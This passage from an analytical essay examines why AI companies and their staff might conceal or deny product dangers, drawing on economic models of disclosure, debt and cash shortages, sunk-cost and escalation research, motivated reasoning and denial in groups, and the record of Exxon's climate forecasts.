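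Between those two thresholds, the company and the public have different interests. If the harm is 5 per cent likely, it costs society $100 billion on average, five times the cost of the admission, but it costs the company only $10 billion, half the cost of the admission. A company that cared only about money would therefore keep quiet even if it fully believed the evidence.

The example probably understates the gap, because it assumes an admission costs society as much as it costs the company. Some of the company's lost sales would go to rivals, so society wouldn't lose that money.

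Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the reasons companies take too little care. Trout also argues that markets discipline companies fairly well over small risks and accidents involving their own products, but much less well over catastrophes that harm people outside the product's market. This fits the threshold rule, because a chatbot that gives bad advice may lose users, which adds to L, while third parties aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in the compulsory insurance he argues for, but a company can't lose more than it has, whether or not his argument is right.

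L can also be much smaller than the company's value. If there is only an even chance that anyone could trace the harm to the company, its average loss falls to $100 billion and its threshold doubles to 20 per cent. The hope of a government rescue has a similar effect, which Trout calls "charity hazard". But if the company also expected a rescue if it ran into trouble because it had withdrawn a dangerous model, C would fall too.

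A high valuation can make a company more willing to admit danger, because it gives the owners more to lose in a disaster. If the company in the example were worth $1 trillion and an admission still cost $20 billion, its threshold would fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If an admission always wiped out a tenth of the company's value, the threshold would stay at 10 per cent however much the company was worth. The threshold rises only if the cost of admitting danger grows faster than the valuation. This could happen to a developer whose valuation rests mostly on future models, since an admission about one model might make investors doubt the later ones. We therefore can't predict much about a company's candour from its valuation alone.

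The rule also assumes that whoever decides whether to admit a danger will still be at the company to bear the loss if a disaster happens. A chief executive who expects to leave in two years would face the consequences of an admission now, while a successor might have to deal with the disaster.

A role-playing exercise suggests that people will keep a dangerous product on sale to protect its revenue. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School reported that none of the 57 groups in his control condition was willing to take a dangerous drug called Panalba off the market, and 79 per cent took active steps to prevent its removal. When Armstrong described this decision in a questionnaire, 97 per cent of respondents called it irresponsible.

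The difference between the players and the people who only read about them is striking, but it doesn't show that lost revenue was the cause. Armstrong attributed the difference to the role of manager, and he later tested whether players would behave better if they felt responsible to everyone the firm affects. A researcher could separate the effect of the money from that of the role by comparing groups whose drug earned a fortune with groups whose drug earned very little. The exercise also put no real sales or patients at risk.

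### The same bill with more or less cash

So far, C has been a sum the company can afford. A company that runs out of cash may lose everything, even if it would have been profitable again within a year.

Two hypothetical developers each owe $3 billion a month in fixed payments and earn $2.5 billion a month from a model already on sale. One has $60 billion in cash and the other has $9 billion. Each finds a fault that will take six months to fix.

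If the fault is in an unreleased model, both can keep selling the old one. They lose whatever the new model would have earned, but their cash keeps falling by only $0.5 billion a month. If the fault is in the model on sale and they withdraw it, their income stops and their cash falls by $3 billion a month.

| | Cash-rich developer | Cash-poor developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $60 billion | $9 billion |
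| After delaying the unreleased model for six months | $57 billion | $6 billion |
| After withdrawing the model on sale for six months | $42 billion | Nothing left after three months |

Both developers would lose the same $15 billion of sales by withdrawing the model. If each company is worth $100 billion, the cash-rich developer has a threshold of 15 per cent. The cash-poor developer would go bankrupt unless it could find more money, so an admission might cost its owners the full $100 billion, which is also the most they could lose in a disaster. C would then equal L, and the threshold would be 100 per cent. Even if the owners were certain that the model would cause a catastrophe, they would have no financial reason to withdraw it, because they would lose everything either way and keeping quiet would delay the loss.

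This is an extreme case, because a company that is short of cash can usually sell shares or borrow. But it would have to do so just after announcing that its main product was unsafe. Suppose that the news halved the value of the cash-poor developer to $50 billion and that it needed another $9 billion to get through the six months. To raise that sum by selling shares, it would have to give the new investors about 15 per cent of the company, compared with about 8 per cent before the announcement. A developer that expects to find problems therefore has a good reason to raise money first, and the best time to ask it for a costly admission may be soon after a large share sale.

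The comparison also suggests that a delayed release is weak evidence of how open a developer would be about a model it already sells. A developer short of cash could be open about an unreleased model's faults but unable to afford the revenue it would lose by admitting faults in its main product. An exception is a company whose lender will provide the next loan only once the new model is out, since even a short delay could bankrupt it.

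This arithmetic doesn't show how developers close to bankruptcy behave. Trout's general list of things that distort how much care a company takes includes financial distress, but the list rests mainly on economic theory. Fear of bankruptcy can also make a company more careful before anything goes wrong, because with little cash it might not survive even a modest accident.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

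Debt gives owners another reason to keep quiet. Once a company has borrowed, its owners may prefer a risky plan to a safe one even when the risky plan is worth less overall, because they keep the profits if it succeeds and share the losses with lenders if it fails. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this problem, called risk shifting, in their 1976 paper *Theory of the Firm*.

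Suppose a company owes its lenders 90 and has doubts about one of its models. If it withdraws the model, the company will be worth 92. If it keeps selling the model, the company is equally likely to end up worth 110 or 50.

| | Company is worth | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| Keep selling, and all goes well | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| Keep selling, and it goes badly | 50 | 50 | 0 |
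| Average if the company keeps selling | 80 | 70 | 10 |

Keeping the model on sale reduces total value by 12 on average, but the owners gain 8 because the lenders lose 20. The owners would be left with almost nothing if they withdrew the model, so they have little to lose by keeping it on sale.

Without any debt, the same owners would withdraw the model, because they would get 92 by withdrawing it and an average of 80 by continuing to sell it. With a debt of 74, they would get 18 if they withdrew it and an average of 18 if they kept selling it. Moderate borrowing therefore does no harm in this example. The owners start to gamble on selling the model only when the debt exceeds 74, or about 80 per cent of what the company is worth if it withdraws the model.

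The table leaves out anyone the model injures. Injured people might sue, but if the company is worth only 50 and already owes 90, they would be competing with the lenders for that 50. The owners would get nothing in the bad case however many people were hurt, so the size of the harm wouldn't affect their choice.

Debt also raises the threshold for admitting danger. If a company has assets worth $200 billion and owes $150 billion, its owners have only $50 billion to lose. An admission that costs them $20 billion is then worth making only if the harm is more than 40 per cent likely, compared with 10 per cent if the company had no debt.

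Lenders know about this problem. They can charge more interest, limit how much they lend, or set conditions on what the company can do. But these conditions protect the lender's money, and a lender that expects to be repaid next year has little reason to worry about harm the model might do in ten years. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders, because a shareholder with stakes in a hundred companies loses little from one bankruptcy, while the chief executive would lose a job and a reputation.

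Risk shifting probably explains the behaviour of heavily indebted neoclouds better than that of the leading developers. Anthropic's valuation gives its owners a lot to lose from a reckless gamble. The neoclouds have more reason to gamble, but they don't usually decide whether a model is safe to release and may never see the test results. They could still press a developer to keep using the chips. Anthropic's position would also change if its share price collapsed, because its fixed computing bills would then affect shareholders much as debt does.

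### Do people throw good money after bad?

Lost revenue, a shortage of cash and heavy debt can make a rational company reluctant to admit danger. People also mistakenly keep going because they have already spent so much, which is known as the sunk cost fallacy.

In an experiment by Arkes and Blumer, students imagined running an airline company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. The project was 90 per cent complete when another firm began selling a plane that was faster, cheaper to run and equally invisible to radar. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the rest of the money to finish their plane. Arkes and Blumer asked other students whether to spend $1 million on the same inferior plane if the company hadn't started it yet, and 10 of 60 said yes.

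The students who had already "spent" the money were also more hopeful. In a follow-up, they put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those starting from nothing, though both groups knew the same things about the rival plane. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the hope caused the spending or the reverse, but sunk costs may affect what people believe as well as what they do.

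Learning about sunk costs didn't seem to prevent the mistake. In another question, students imagined they had accidentally bought tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend and had to choose between a $100 trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the $100 trip, and the share was almost the same among economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester.

In the plane experiment, however, the plane with the large sunk cost was also nearly finished, so some students may have wanted to continue just to complete it. A trained model awaiting release also has a large sunk cost and is nearly finished, so it would be hard to tell which of the two made a developer unwilling to give it up.

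Arkes and Blumer also tested the effect with real money. They sold season tickets for a university theatre at three randomly assigned prices. People who paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average over the first five plays, while those who got a discount of $2 or $7 used about 3.3. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The experiment was more realistic than a questionnaire, but the final sample was only 54 people, and the early difference was significant only because Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, which require a smaller difference to reach significance.

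Later experiments with real rewards found a smaller effect. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse lottery. People's tendency to overvalue things because they own them explained only about a third of these choices.

### Does it matter who made the first decision?

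An AI company's chief executive has usually argued for the spending in public, and might find it harder than a newcomer to admit that it was a mistake. The classic evidence is Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), which had 240 business students role-play decisions at a company in decline. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that someone else had already chosen. Staw then told the students how the divisions had performed over the next five years and gave them another $20 million to split between the two as they liked.

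The students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8 per cent of the new money into the same division if they learned that the choice had gone badly, and 46.0 per cent if they learned that it had gone well. Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment.

The pattern has not held up well. Armstrong, who had run the Panalba exercise, obtained Staw's original materials and changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports seven comparisons involving 365 people. In five, people put slightly less money into a failing choice than into a successful one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Across all seven, people reinvested an average of 54.1 per cent after bad news and about 55 per cent after good news.

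Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers repeated Staw's own scenario in Polish with another 365 people, as they reported in *Economics and Business Review* (2021). Participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it first, which suggests that the explanation isn't simply that people treat advertising differently from research. But the study left out a step in which Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to justify it. Białek and colleagues thought this step would confuse the results, but explaining a decision may be part of what commits people to it, and chief executives regularly have to explain theirs to investors.

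FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this attempt as a failed replication and one other as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Being responsible for a decision may well make some people cling to it, but the effect is too unreliable to assume in any particular chief executive.

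Questionnaires may also exaggerate the broader sunk-cost effect. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people showed the effect in imaginary scenarios but did the opposite when they had to act. The fact that 41 of 48 students said they would finish an inferior plane is therefore a poor guide to how often a company would release a model it believed to be dangerous. A company's board, auditors or rivals might also point out the mistake, though a board that approved the spending may be just as keen to defend it.

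Staw's students may not have made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that he didn't give them enough information to work out which division would earn more from the next dollar. A struggling division might need the money more, and research can take longer than five years to pay off. An AI developer could reasonably make the same argument for spending more on a model with a safety fault, since another few months of work might fix it. But spending more to repair the model doesn't expose the public to the fault, while selling it in the meantime does.

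### When stopping looks unreliable

Armstrong and colleagues note that it can be rational for a manager to support a project the firm ought to drop, because the manager's future may depend on having no failures on record.

Other people may reward someone for sticking with a failing course. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) describes three experiments with 3,888 people, in which observers thought decision-makers who did this were more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. The researchers concluded that these decision-makers really were more trustworthy. If so, the observers were right to treat stubbornness as a sign that someone would keep other promises, and a person who knew this would have a good reason to be stubborn.

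This matters to a company that has to keep raising money. A chief executive who has persuaded investors to pay for a data centre will probably need them again for the next one. If they see a cancelled model as a sign that the company doesn't finish what it starts, future funding will be more expensive, and that added expense belongs in C along with the lost sales. But investors who admire persistence in a plan that is losing money might not admire it in a company that goes on selling something dangerous. A reputation for candour could then be worth more than one for persistence, and an admission would cost less than the company feared.

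Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, found that people were most likely to persist when others had invested in the plan or when persistence made them look reliable. The effect faded when they had no audience and owed nobody anything. This suggests that the timing of a company's promises matters. A developer that finds a fault before it has told anyone about a new model can drop the model quietly. Once it has promised investors a release date, it has to explain the delay to them, even if it has spent no more money.

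## Does financial exposure change what people believe, or only what they say?

A manager who keeps quiet because an admission would cost too much still knows how dangerous the system is. But money might also change his estimate of p, the probability of harm. If he has a lot to lose, he may persuade himself that harm is much less likely than the evidence suggests, and so keep selling the system with a clear conscience.

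Suppose two managers see test results that indicate a 12 per cent chance of disaster, and their company does better by admitting danger only if the chance is above 15 per cent. The first manager believes the results and conceals them. The second engages in motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants to be true, and puts the chance at 3 per cent. A new law then doubles what the company would lose in a disaster, which halves the threshold for admitting danger to 7.5 per cent. The first manager now does better by speaking up, but the second still sees no reason to.

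Disclosure rules can work when a company knows of a danger and hides it. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming while the company cast doubt on the subject in public, and a court order or a leak can reveal internal forecasts like theirs. Disclosure works badly on a manager who has persuaded himself that the danger is small. If he puts the risk at 3 per cent in his private emails, he would give the same figure under oath. A regulator would learn more from the raw test results than from his opinion of them.

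People can also avoid bad news before it arrives, which Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, distinguishes from denying it afterward. He cites experiments in which some people paid not to learn how they ranked on intelligence or looks, and evidence that far more investors check their portfolios online on days when the market is up. An AI company could avoid bad news by not running a test. It would then have no results to disclose, so a disclosure rule would achieve little unless the regulator also required the test.

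### Do managers sit on bad news?

Researchers who study concealment usually can't see what managers know, so they have to infer it. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, inferred it from share prices. Suppose good news should raise a company's share price by 5 per cent. If managers hint at it beforehand, the price might rise by 3 per cent before the announcement and only 2 per cent on the day. If they keep equally bad news secret until they must announce it, the whole 5 per cent fall comes on the day. Kothari and colleagues found that prices did fall more when companies announced bad news than they rose when companies announced good news, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

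The announcements were dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a short review of the study. The difference shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, an American rule that stops companies from giving selected investors news before the public. This suggests some of the difference came from leaks of good news, not only from managers delaying bad news. The review also notes that the method assumes an efficient market. If investors overreact to bad news, prices would fall further after it even if managers never delayed anything.

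Other studies had reached conflicting conclusions. In *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) used short interest to look for signs of bad news that managers had not announced. Short interest is the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. They also concluded that managers tend to withhold bad news. The tendency was stronger when managers had more reason to support the share price and weaker when the company faced a higher risk of lawsuits.

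Newly listed companies are a closer match for Anthropic. After a public offering, insiders usually can't sell their shares until a lock-up period ends. *Large shareholders and disclosure strategies* (Ertimur, Sletten and Sunder, 2014) found that companies delayed bad news around the end of the lock-up, which let existing shareholders sell at better prices. The delays were more pronounced when venture capitalists owned more of the shares. There was no significant delay when the risk of a lawsuit was high or when managers were trading shares themselves.

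This looks more like concealment than self-deception, since a manager who had persuaded himself that the news was good would have no reason to withhold it until other people had sold. But these managers were hiding ordinary financial news, which the company's accounts would probably reveal before long. A developer could withhold a worrying safety test result for years if no law required its publication and nobody leaked it.

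### Did mortgage managers believe in the boom?

House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent. During the boom, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. Many people later assumed that the managers who did this had seen the crash coming and carried on anyway.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what mortgage securitization managers did with their own homes. Someone paid to sell mortgage securities might praise the housing market at work whatever he believed, but he would be unlikely to buy a second home if he expected a crash soon.

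Cheng and colleagues compared 400 mid-level securitisation managers, taken from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Public records showed when each person had bought and sold homes. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

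They did neither. In 2005, the managers made 12.1 purchases of second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and owning several homes, the managers' rate differed significantly from the analysts' but not from the lawyers'. They estimated that the managers' portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010. About 2.7 points of this gap came from the managers' buying and selling, and the rest from the homes they already owned in 2000.

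Managers who issued mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers who bought the securities as investments. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than those at the firms that came through it best. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew a crash was coming.

But the study doesn't show that money caused their optimism, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell from their tests why the managers were unaware of the bubble. People who already believed in property may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business. The managers' incomes also rose during the boom, which gave them more to spend on houses, though there was little sign that their purchases were cautious relative to their income. And perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available at the time.

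Some people who sold mortgage securities did know they were bad. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which employees called them garbage. But someone can know that a particular bundle of loans is poor and still believe that house prices in general will keep rising. Staff at an AI company could do the reverse, sincerely fearing future AI while playing down the faults of the model on sale.

Bénabou cites another study of the crisis, by Foote and colleagues, which found that analysts at the banks understood fairly well what would happen to their mortgage securities if house prices fell. But they thought such a fall was very unlikely, even after prices had started dropping across the country. An AI researcher could likewise describe a catastrophe in detail but see no need to act because he had persuaded himself it was very unlikely.

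### Giving people an interest at random

The mortgage managers chose their own careers, so their optimism may have come before their financial exposure. Experiments can rule this out by randomly assigning people a financial stake.

In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students negotiated in pairs over a road accident. One student in each pair played a plaintiff claiming $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading them too. They earned money or marks for an accurate guess, so they had a reason to give their real opinion. On average, plaintiffs still guessed about $21,800 more than defendants did, in a case where the judge had awarded $30,560.

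Babcock and colleagues asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Those pairs' guesses differed by only about $4,700, and 4 per cent of them failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias hadn't helped, because they expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune. An executive who has read about motivated reasoning may therefore be no less prone to it.

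*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information. If this is right, two people can read the same file and disagree without either of them lying.

As in the Panalba exercise, these students had a role to play as well as something to gain. An experiment by Mayraz, which Bénabou cites, comes closer to isolating the effect of money. Mayraz assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and paid them to predict that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they would gain from a high price or a low one.

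Owning shares can also change people's political views. For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the March 2015 election. They randomly assigned 1,036 to receive shares, or vouchers to buy shares, and the other 309 to a control group. Most of the holdings tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and stock indices. Each was worth about $50 or $100 at the start, and participants could trade part of it every week for up to seven weeks. They were asked about politics in separate surveys, and only eight guessed that the study had anything to do with politics.

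In the control group, 24.8 per cent voted for left-wing parties, which generally supported peace talks with the Palestinians. Among those assigned shares or vouchers, 30.9 per cent did. The right-wing vote was 35.8 per cent in the control group and 31.2 per cent in the group assigned shares or vouchers, a difference that was just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. Jha and Shayo had recruited extra centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the shift to the left to 4.3 percentage points and increased the shift away from the right to 5.1.

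About a third of those assigned shares or vouchers had to cash them in just before the election, so they no longer had a financial reason to vote for peace talks. Their votes shifted at least as much as the rest of the group's. Jha and Shayo therefore think owning shares changed what people wanted. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later. This complicates comparing how freely AI employees speak before and after they sell their shares, because if owning the shares had changed their beliefs, selling them might not change their beliefs back.

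The study doesn't show that owning shares in an AI company would make someone play down the danger. The voters held stock indices or shares in banks and telephone companies, which tend to benefit from peace, and Jha and Shayo would expect a weaker effect from large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict. An employee of an AI developer has a large stake in one company that makes the technology. Owning shares also made the voters more worried about a danger, apparently in part because following the market drew their attention to the economic risks of conflict. A saver with a pension spread across the whole economy might similarly worry more about an AI disaster, but might also worry more about a slowdown that hurt technology shares.

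### How denial spreads among colleagues

In Bénabou's model, denial can spread through an organisation even if nobody puts pressure on anyone. A group of people working on a joint project all receive the same bad news about it. Each can accept the news and stop, or deny it and carry on. They care about how the project turns out, but while they wait they also enjoy hoping for success and suffer from dreading failure. Denial makes the wait more pleasant but leads to worse decisions.

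Whether a person benefits from denial depends on what everyone else does. The numbers here are invented and cover the simplest case, in which people who deny the news forget it completely. If everyone works on the project, each person gains 20 if it is sound and loses 20 if it is unsound. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from a person's own work and the rest from her colleagues'. The effort of working subtracts 1, and the hope or dread she feels beforehand adds or subtracts a fifth of whatever she expects to gain or lose.

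Suppose the project is unsound and her colleagues stop. If she stops too, she gains and loses nothing. If she denies the news and keeps working, she gains hope worth 4, spends 1 on the work and later loses 4 from the damage the work does. Her total is −1, so she is better off accepting the news.

Now suppose her colleagues carry on. She will lose 16 because of them whatever she does. If she faces the facts, she also dreads that loss, which takes away another 3.2 and leaves her with −19.2. If she joins them in denial, she enjoys hope worth 4, puts 1 into the work and later loses the full 20. That leaves her with −17, which is better than −19.2.

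| | Colleagues accept the news and stop | Colleagues deny the news and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the news and stops | 0 | −19.2 |
| She denies the news and carries on | −1 | −17 |

The group can therefore settle into either facing the facts or denying them, because nobody gains by switching alone. If everyone is in denial, each person gets −17 when they could all have had 0. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

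Denial doesn't spread if colleagues' optimism is helpful. For example, a project may be disappointing but harmless, and optimistic colleagues' hard work may still earn everyone a little money. Their optimism then makes the truth easier to bear, so each person has less reason to deny it.

Managers have more influence than their subordinates in this model, because a manager's mistakes usually hurt subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes hurt the manager. Subordinates therefore tend to adopt their manager's beliefs, whether the manager is realistic or in denial. The model also gives a reason to protect dissenters before anything goes wrong, because once bad news arrives, everyone may prefer to ignore the person who brings it.

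The same thing can happen to investors. If others keep investing in an overbuilt market, prices will fall further when the boom ends. People who already own the assets therefore face a larger loss, which gives them more reason to believe the boom will last.

### Would it spread through an AI company?

A single Anthropic employee can usually do little to change the value of her own stock, but her colleagues' decisions together could make her rich or wipe out her savings. This fits the model well. Denial also carries little risk for her, because her own mistakes do her little damage.

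Stock options can make hope more valuable. In the example, suppose options raised her gain from a sound project from 20 to 30 without adding to her loss from an unsound one. Hope would then be worth 6, and denial would leave her with +1 even if all her colleagues had accepted the facts. Ordinary shares needn't do this, because they can also increase the possible loss. If the gain and the loss both rose to 30, denial would leave her with −1, as before.

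Whether denial would spread depends on who bears the harm. If releasing a dangerous model would lead to lawsuits and wreck the share price, her colleagues' denial would put her savings at risk, and under the model she would be tempted to join them. But if the harm fell on strangers while the shares kept rising, her colleagues' denial would make her richer. She could then admit the danger to herself without fearing for her savings, and would only have to decide whether to speak. If the model is right, staff will tend to deceive themselves about dangers that could ruin the company, and are more likely to recognise, and perhaps conceal, dangers that would harm only outsiders. A danger to all of humanity would threaten the staff too, so they might deny it even if they owned no stock.

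Some of the model's other assumptions fit AI developers less well. Everyone in the model receives the same bad news, but a developer might show the results of a safety test to only a few people. The rest would be uninformed rather than in denial. The people in the basic model also can't leave. An employee who can sell her shares or join a rival has less to fear from her colleagues' mistakes, and so less reason to deny them.

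If beliefs pass from leaders to their staff, we would expect Anthropic's staff to take the dangers of future AI seriously, since Amodei warns about them in public. People in the model act on what they believe, so it doesn't fit the chief executives Russell describes, who believe in the danger and carry on anyway.

When Bénabou published the model, no one had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official investigations of organisations such as NASA and Enron. Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with the model, but they don't show whether the mortgage managers got their optimism from one another.

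### What do AI researchers' own estimates show?

The obvious test is to ask AI researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is and compare the answers of those who own stock in AI companies with the answers of those who don't. No published survey appears to have done this in a way that separates the effect of financial exposure from self-selection.

A simple comparison of industry and academic researchers wouldn't show whether financial exposure changes beliefs. Self-selection could raise the industry's average level of concern about AI as well as lower it, because some people join a company hoping to make AI safer. Industry researchers may also have seen unreleased models that academics haven't. Academics who have a company grant or hope for a company job have some financial exposure too.

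Yampolskiy's claim about stock options therefore remains untested. He also quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because a machine that could outperform them threatens their self-worth. A well-paid researcher could have both motives, and no one could tell from a low risk estimate on a questionnaire which one had influenced the answer.

A survey also records only what people are willing to say. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at home purchases, because a crash would hurt anyone who had just bought a house. Share sales by AI employees are much harder to interpret. An employee might keep her shares because she thinks the technology is safe, or because she thinks it is dangerous but will make money anyway. She might also sell them for an unrelated reason, such as buying a house.

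## How did fossil-fuel investments affect the acceptance of climate evidence?

Researchers can compare an oil company's private estimates of danger with what happened, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. Exxon's scientists began forecasting global warming in the 1970s, and the company publicly disputed it for decades. Those forecasts can now be checked against measured temperatures. Economists have also estimated how much individual companies stood to lose from a climate law and compared those losses with the companies' spending on lobbying.

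### How a temperature limit strands reserves

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so global warming depends mainly on the total amount people emit. To keep warming below a certain temperature, people can emit only a roughly fixed amount more, which scientists call the carbon budget.

*The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming* (McGlade and Ekins, 2015) provides the standard calculation of what limiting warming means for fuel owners. It uses a budget of about 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2011 to 2050, which would give at least an even chance of staying below 2°C. Burning all the world's fossil-fuel reserves would release about three times that much.

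*Unburnable fossil fuels* (Carter, 2015) defines a reserve as the quantity of fuel that companies could recover under current economic conditions. Resource estimates are larger because they also include fuel that only future technology could reach. The threefold excess counts only reserves, so it excludes oil that nobody knows how to extract. Companies could already produce these reserves, and investors had reason to pay for them.

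McGlade and Ekins calculated that the world would have to leave a third of its oil reserves, half of its gas and over 80 per cent of its coal unused until 2050 to stay within the carbon budget. The share is largest for coal because it releases the most carbon dioxide per unit of energy. Capturing carbon dioxide at power stations and burying it would make little difference, according to PRI, a network of investors that summarised the results. Looking for more oil would also be largely pointless, since a new field could only replace production from an old one.

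These shares come from an economic model that calculates the cheapest way to stay within the budget. No law divides the budget among companies, so an oil company can accept the total and still tell its investors that coal mines or another country's oil fields will close instead. The industry as a whole owns more fuel than it could sell within the budget, but no single company has to admit that its own reserves are worth less.

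### Who would lose the money?

In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022) estimated how much investors could lose on stranded oil and gas fields by comparing two forecasts for 43,439 sites. In the first, governments kept their existing policies and the world warmed by about 3.5°C. In the second, the European Union and East Asia kept their promises to reach net-zero emissions, and warming stopped at about 2°C. If investors had switched from the first forecast to the second in 2022, the value of their expected profits over the next 15 years would have fallen by $1.4 trillion.

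Semieniuk and colleagues then traced the loss through a network of 1.8 million companies to the people and governments that ultimately owned the sites. About 39 per cent of the loss fell on sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But oil companies based in those countries also own fields abroad, and investors there own shares in foreign oil companies, so ultimate owners in the OECD bore 55.5 per cent of the loss. Britain's share was nine times as large when the loss was assigned by company headquarters as when it was assigned by the location of the oil fields.

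Governments would bear about a third of the loss, $484 billion, mostly outside the OECD. Private individuals would bear more than half. Pension funds would bear $90 billion through direct ownership and probably much more through asset managers. At 239 companies, the loss would exceed the shareholders' entire stake, making the companies technically insolvent and exposing lenders to a $129 billion shortfall.

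The total loss is a poor guide to who would resist, because resistance depends on how concentrated each loss is. The richest tenth of American households would bear about 82 per cent of the losses that fall on the United States, but would lose only 0.4 per cent of their wealth. They therefore have little reason to deceive themselves about the climate, whereas an oil company has nothing else to fall back on. Workers and suppliers may also have more at stake than shareholders, since the lost revenue that would have paid them is on average four times the lost profit.

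The $1.4 trillion estimate depends heavily on what investors already expected. If share prices in 2022 allowed for some climate policy, investors had less to lose. Semieniuk and colleagues acknowledge that these expectations are extremely difficult to measure, and they tried three other pairs of forecasts. In all three, more than 15 per cent of the loss moved to OECD investors. The estimate also leaves out coal, although a larger share of coal reserves than of oil or gas reserves would have to stay in the ground.

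### What did Exxon's scientists forecast?

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by staff of Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. It identified 16 temperature forecasts that the company's scientists made or passed on between 1977 and 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed.

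By the simplest measure, ten of the 16 forecasts were consistent with the temperatures later recorded. Twelve were consistent once Supran and colleagues allowed for differences between the forecast and actual amounts of carbon dioxide. Some documents gave high, middle and low versions of one forecast, so the matches can also be counted by graph or table. Counted that way, ten of 12 match the recorded temperatures. The often-quoted range of 63 to 83 per cent runs from ten of 16 to ten of 12.

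On average, Exxon's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in forecasts by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues gave each forecast a skill score, where 100 per cent is perfect and zero is no better than assuming no change in temperature. Exxon's own models averaged 72 per cent. NASA scientist James Hansen's forecasts, presented to the US Congress in 1988, scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

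Supran and colleagues set the company's research beside its public statements.

| Subject | What company scientists had reported | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| How much carbon dioxide matters | A 1982 forecast implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million than at 450 | In 2015, chief executive Rex Tillerson said nobody really knew the difference, because "the models simply are not that good" |
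| When people would be able to detect human-caused warming | Around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004, the company said scientific uncertainties still limited its ability to judge the human role |
| A coming ice age | A 1977 briefing expected the Earth to become hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years | A 2001 press release recalled that people in the 1970s "were concerned about global cooling" |
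| The carbon budget for 2015–2100 | Between 251 and 716 billion tonnes of carbon; recent estimates are 442 to 651 billion | Supran and colleagues know of no warning to investors or the public |

The company's doubts about the science also did not match what its own scientists were reporting. A 1988 memo set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the evidence for global warming. Its scientists had reported a margin of error of about 21 per cent in their forecasts, close to the 16 per cent that academics gave, and none had suggested that the warming might not happen.

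Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares, so they are not neutral. But the forecasts are now public, so anyone can compare them with the temperature record.

### What does the Exxon record say about money and belief?

Exxon paid its scientists with oil money, and they still forecast the effects of burning oil about as well as anyone. Upton Sinclair's remark that a salary can get in the way of understanding does not fit their case well, since an employer can pay scientists to be accurate and then ignore their findings.

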